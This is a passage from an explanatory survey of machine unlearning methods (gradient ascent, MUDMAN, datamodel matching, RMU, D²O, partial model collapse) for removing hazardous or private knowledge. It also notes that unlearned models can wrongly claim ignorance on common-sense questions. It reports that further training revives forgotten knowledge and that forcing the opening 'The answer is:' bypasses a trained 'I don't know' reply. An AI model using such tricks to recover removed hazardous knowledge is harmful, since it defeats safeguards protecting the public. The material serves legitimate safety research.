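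Descent on retained data can even make matters worse when combined with ascent on similar forgotten data. Suppose a classifier has one weight w, and every example, retained or forgotten, has the same loss e^(−w). With a small penalty on large weights, ordinary training minimises

e^(−w) + 0.05w²

which is lowest at w = 1.75. Retraining without the forgotten examples gives exactly the same answer. If training subtracts the average forget loss from the average retain loss, however, the two cancel and only 0.05w² remains. The weight then falls to zero and the classifier loses everything it has learned.

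Mavrothalassitis and colleagues prove a broader version for a form of logistic regression in which some forgotten and retained examples share a feature. Over a range of forget-set sizes, descent-ascent moves the original model's weight in the opposite direction from retraining. Stopping early does not help in these cases because even the first step goes the wrong way, so it would be better to leave the model unchanged.

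Further training on retained data cannot always repair the damage. In another of their examples, a classifier gets 13 of 14 points right, and two of four identical points must be forgotten. Retraining without those two points would leave the decision boundary almost unchanged, with 11 of the remaining 12 points correct. Gradient ascent on the two deleted points cancels descent on the two identical points that should stay, so the boundary moves to a position that gets only 10 right. Later training can get stuck there because small changes in any direction raise the loss.

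The researchers also ran gradient ascent on CIFAR-10 classifiers, both alone and combined with gradient descent on retained data. They compared the predictions of 100 unlearned models with those of 100 retrained ones. Most settings either hardly changed the original model or broke it. For one forget set of 100 images (0.2% of the data), some runs with retained data moved the model closer to the retrained ones without breaking it. Those runs took about a quarter as much computation as full retraining.

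The theory covers simple models, and random deletions are an extreme case of overlap. A model retrained without TOFU's invented authors would not know them, so it is reasonable for unlearning to lower accuracy on those facts. But the answers about forgotten and retained authors still share grammar, common words and ways of answering a question, so the two sets are not independent in TOFU either.

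### Avoiding damage instead of repairing it

Overlap also shows up in individual training steps. If the gradients of the forget and retain losses point in opposing directions, each step undoes part of the other's work. Patel and Qiu reduce this conflict by looking one step ahead. Their method takes a trial step on the retain loss L_r, measures the forget loss L_f at the new position, and then updates the original parameters θ. For a small trial step of size α, this is approximately the same as minimising

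L_r(θ) + L_f(θ) − α ∇L_r(θ)·∇L_f(θ)

The last term favours parameters at which both losses can fall together.

Reducing conflict helps, but it does not consistently outperform other methods. On CIFAR-10 with 10% of the images to forget, the resulting models differed from retrained ones by an average of 0.89 points over four measures, compared with 1.62 for the best competing method and 4.42 for gradient ascent. With half of the images to forget, the new method's gap was 2.62 points, while another method's was 2.18.

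A stricter approach blocks the conflicting parts of an update. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025) calls this disruption masking. The method compares the gradients of the unlearning loss and the retain loss for each weight, and changes the weight only if both have the same sign. The permitted changes then also lower the retain loss, but this is guaranteed only for small steps and for the retained examples used in the comparison.

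*Unlearning Needs to be More Selective*, a progress report on the same project, argues that preventing damage takes less computing power and leaves less damage behind than repairing it afterwards. Developers have already spent large amounts of computing power tuning a model's weights, and retraining on a limited retain set will not repair everything that careless updates have broken.

In a simple example of such damage from the report, training a model to forget that Paris is the capital of France also made it forget, about 75% as strongly, that Rome is the capital of Italy. The false statement that Paris is the capital of Italy did not become less likely, and the effect hardly carried over to languages with other alphabets. The researchers suggest that the model had partly lost its understanding of the English word "capital" in that context.

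This also affects how permanent the forgetting is. Across hundreds of small experiments, nearly every method raised the loss on the data to be forgotten, but a little further training usually restored the knowledge immediately. For example, if a model can't name the capital of France because it has lost the concept of a capital, training it on the capitals of other countries could bring back the answer.

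MUDMAN combines the mask with meta-learning, which trains a copy of the model to recover the unwanted knowledge so that unlearning can locate and target it again. With the drop in MMLU score limited to one point, it outperformed the previous best method, TAR, by 40%.

A commenter objected that the retain loss rose so much in one of the report's plots that the model would have become much less capable. The researchers replied that they had deliberately used fast training there to compare the amount of disruption. They agreed that the drop in accuracy on hazardous questions was disappointing, and reported that a newer version lowered accuracy from 40% to 28% with very little damage. When they tried to remove a model's tendency to make threats, further training could still bring it back.

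### Missing targets

Even when an update is perfectly selective, developers still need to know when to stop. Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024) call this the missing-targets problem in *Attribute-to-Delete*. The loss on a forgotten example should rise only to the value it would have in a model retrained without it, but developers don't know that value. Examples also have different target values and reach them at different times, so no single stopping point suits them all.

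The loss on some examples should hardly rise. In an accompanying article, Georgiev, Park and colleagues quote a sentence from *Harry Potter* about someone making telephone calls and shouting. The sentence could appear in many other books, so a model that was never trained on *Harry Potter* might predict it just as well.

If developers did know the retrained model's outputs, they could train towards them directly. Let f be the current model's output on an example and h the retrained model's. Minimising

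(f − h)²

pushes the output towards h from either side. The push shrinks as the output gets close and reverses if it goes too far, so the time at which training stops matters much less.

Georgiev and colleagues tested this idea by retraining image classifiers and using the retrained models' outputs as targets. The original model came to match the retrained one with less than 5% of the computation of full retraining, while partial retraining needed more than 60% to do as well on the forget set. Longer training rarely made results worse on individual examples, and about 4% of the training data was enough to serve as retained examples.

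A developer who already had the retrained model would not need to unlearn anything, so the practical version, datamodel matching, predicts its outputs. It estimates how much each training example contributes to the model's output on a given input and subtracts the contributions of the forgotten ones:

predicted output = current output − sum of the forgotten examples' contributions

The original model is then trained to match these predictions. On CIFAR-10 and a subset of ImageNet, the results came close to full retraining and beat all the methods based on gradient ascent, which often did worse than no unlearning at all. The results matched retraining less closely for a minority of examples, especially retained ones.

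Estimating the contributions takes a lot of computation, because the researchers trained between 1,000 and 40,000 classifiers on different parts of the data to do it. They leave this computation out of their comparison because it is done once and can serve many deletion requests. For a single request, retraining once would take far less computation. An approximate estimator called TRAK needed a thousandth of the computation but gave worse results. The experiments did not include language models.

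### A random target for internal activations

RMU, or representation misdirection for unlearning, uses a target that needs no prediction. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced it to remove knowledge that could help people develop weapons or carry out cyberattacks. At the start of training, RMU picks a random direction u and a length c. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) writes the loss as

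L_RMU = α_f × average ‖z_f − cu‖² + α_r × average ‖z_r − z_ref‖²

where z_f is the model's internal activation on hazardous text, z_r is its activation on retained text, and z_ref is the original model's activation on that same retained text. The constants α_f and α_r set the weight of each part.

Both parts of the RMU loss are squared distances, so neither can fall below zero. As the activation approaches its target, cu, the gradient on it shrinks. RMU therefore avoids the runaway loss of gradient ascent, although both methods aim to make a model worse at something.

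RMU reduced accuracy on the hazardous questions to the level of guessing while barely changing MMLU scores, according to the Center for AI Safety's summary of *The WMDP Benchmark*, which uses an earlier name for the method. However, RMU does not train the model to give any particular reply, so the model can invent answers, as it did in the experiments by Gu and colleagues.

*Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises RMU's random direction as indiscriminate, and instead moves only the features that matter most for the forget set, each in a chosen direction. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) argues that RMU mostly changes activations along the directions in which they already vary most, and that later training easily reverses such changes. Its method instead concentrates the changes on directions in which activations vary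 less.

Another method, from *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), led to lower accuracy on hazardous questions than RMU and slightly higher MMLU scores in tests on Phi-1.5 and Zephyr-7B. RMU remains a common baseline. A fixed target like the one it uses guarantees that training has a stopping point, but not that the resulting model is a good one.

### The model's own answers as positive examples

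For text, the positive target can be a stock refusal such as "I don't know", but models can learn to give it to questions they should answer. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained this way on TOFU also claimed ignorance when asked common-sense questions. Other methods therefore take their positive examples from the model itself.

Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Negating Negatives*, wanted to use only human labels of harmful answers, because the supposedly good answers in safety datasets are often harmful too. For each harmful answer y⁻, their method, D²O, samples K answers y_1 to y_K from the model. In their main setting, it minimises

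−log σ( β × average of log(π(y_i)/ρ(y_i)) − α log(π(y⁻)/ρ(y⁻)) )

where σ is the same function as in DPO. If the samples came from the reference model ρ itself, the first term would estimate −βD(ρ‖π), a KL anchor in the order that protects existing answers.

They trained Alpaca-7B, an open model that follows instructions, on about 14,000 prompts with K = 11. Separate reward models scored harmfulness, where lower is better, and helpfulness, where higher is better. GPT-4 compared the answers with the original model's:

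| Training | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.36 | −11.86 | – |
| Gradient ascent | 1.21 | −12.01 | 20.1% |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | −1.02 | −13.39 | 32.4% |
| D²O without the model's own answers | −0.91 | −13.49 | 34.3% |
| D²O without special instructions | 1.09 | −12.45 | 21.8% |
| D²O | −4.27 | −13.17 | 61.8% |

Many comparisons were ties, so a win rate below 50% does not necessarily mean the model got worse. D²O reduced harmfulness the most and left the MMLU score unchanged, but made answers less helpful than before training.

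When sampling the positive examples, Duan and colleagues added instructions to the prompt, including moral ones, that led the model to write safer and more varied answers. Without these "special instructions", harmfulness hardly fell. This is expected given the KL term, since ordinary samples from a harmful model anchor it to its harmful behaviour. Although people labelled only bad answers, the method also relied on instructions that described good ones.

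Sampling also requires more computation. D²O's dataset contained 168,000 answers, compared with 28,000 in the standard DPO dataset. In a test on another model, Phi-3-mini, using GPT-4o to help select better positive examples raised helpfulness from −2.16 to 0.78, while harmfulness changed only from −15.13 to −15.35. The negative examples were evidently enough to make the model safer, even without better positive ones.

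### Partial model collapse

Partial Model Collapse (PMC) is a more radical method that never trains on the unwanted answer. *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* (Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2026) bases it on the finding that models lose information when they train repeatedly on their own output. PMC causes this loss deliberately, but only for questions whose answers the model should forget.

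For each such question, PMC samples several answers and gives higher scores to those whose wording overlaps less with the original model's answer. It picks one, favouring high scores, and trains the model to produce it. Ordinary training on retained questions protects the rest of the model's behaviour.

The four-answer example shows why this can work. Suppose each round takes five samples, picks the one with the highest score, and refits the model exactly to these picks. If A scores 0 and the others all score 1, A is picked only when all five samples are A. Its probability falls from 0.50 to 0.03 in the first round and to below one in ten million in the second. B, C and D keep their proportions and approach 0.60, 0.38 and 0.02, the same result as the KL anchor with β = 2.

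If gibberish differs from the original answer slightly more than B and C do, however, the same rule raises D's probability from 0.01 to 0.05, 0.22, 0.72 and then above 0.99 within four rounds. Scholten and colleagues prove that an idealised version of PMC converges to the highest possible score, so the choice of score determines what the model eventually says. In their experiments, which did not try to select for coherent replies, the model settled into invented answers, gibberish or general statements that the information was unavailable.

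When models had to forget 10% of the authors in TOFU, PMC balanced forgetting and retained ability better than gradient ascent, NPO and training on refusals. The researchers tried 100 settings for each method and tested models with up to 12 billion parameters. However, they measured forgetting by the overlap in wording with the correct answers, which is close to what PMC trains the model to reduce, and gibberish would also score very well on this measure.

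Their tests for side effects are more informative. NPO lowered the probability of words from the forget set in unrelated Wikipedia text by an average of 0.12 compared with a model trained only on the retained authors. PMC caused no such general shift. In multiple-choice questions, NPO, but not PMC, often made the correct answer the least likely option, which is the kind of leak Chen and colleagues warned about.

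Models trained with PMC also revealed less when the researchers sampled 100 answers to each question, or forced the model to begin with "The answer is:". In models trained to say "I don't know", that opening bypassed the stock reply and exposed much of the supposedly forgotten information.

The method requires extra computation for sampling, and the model temporarily loses much of its general ability while its old answers collapse. The model must also start with some probability of giving an acceptable alternative, or sampling will never find one. Scholten and colleagues did not test whether further training could bring the forgotten answers back.
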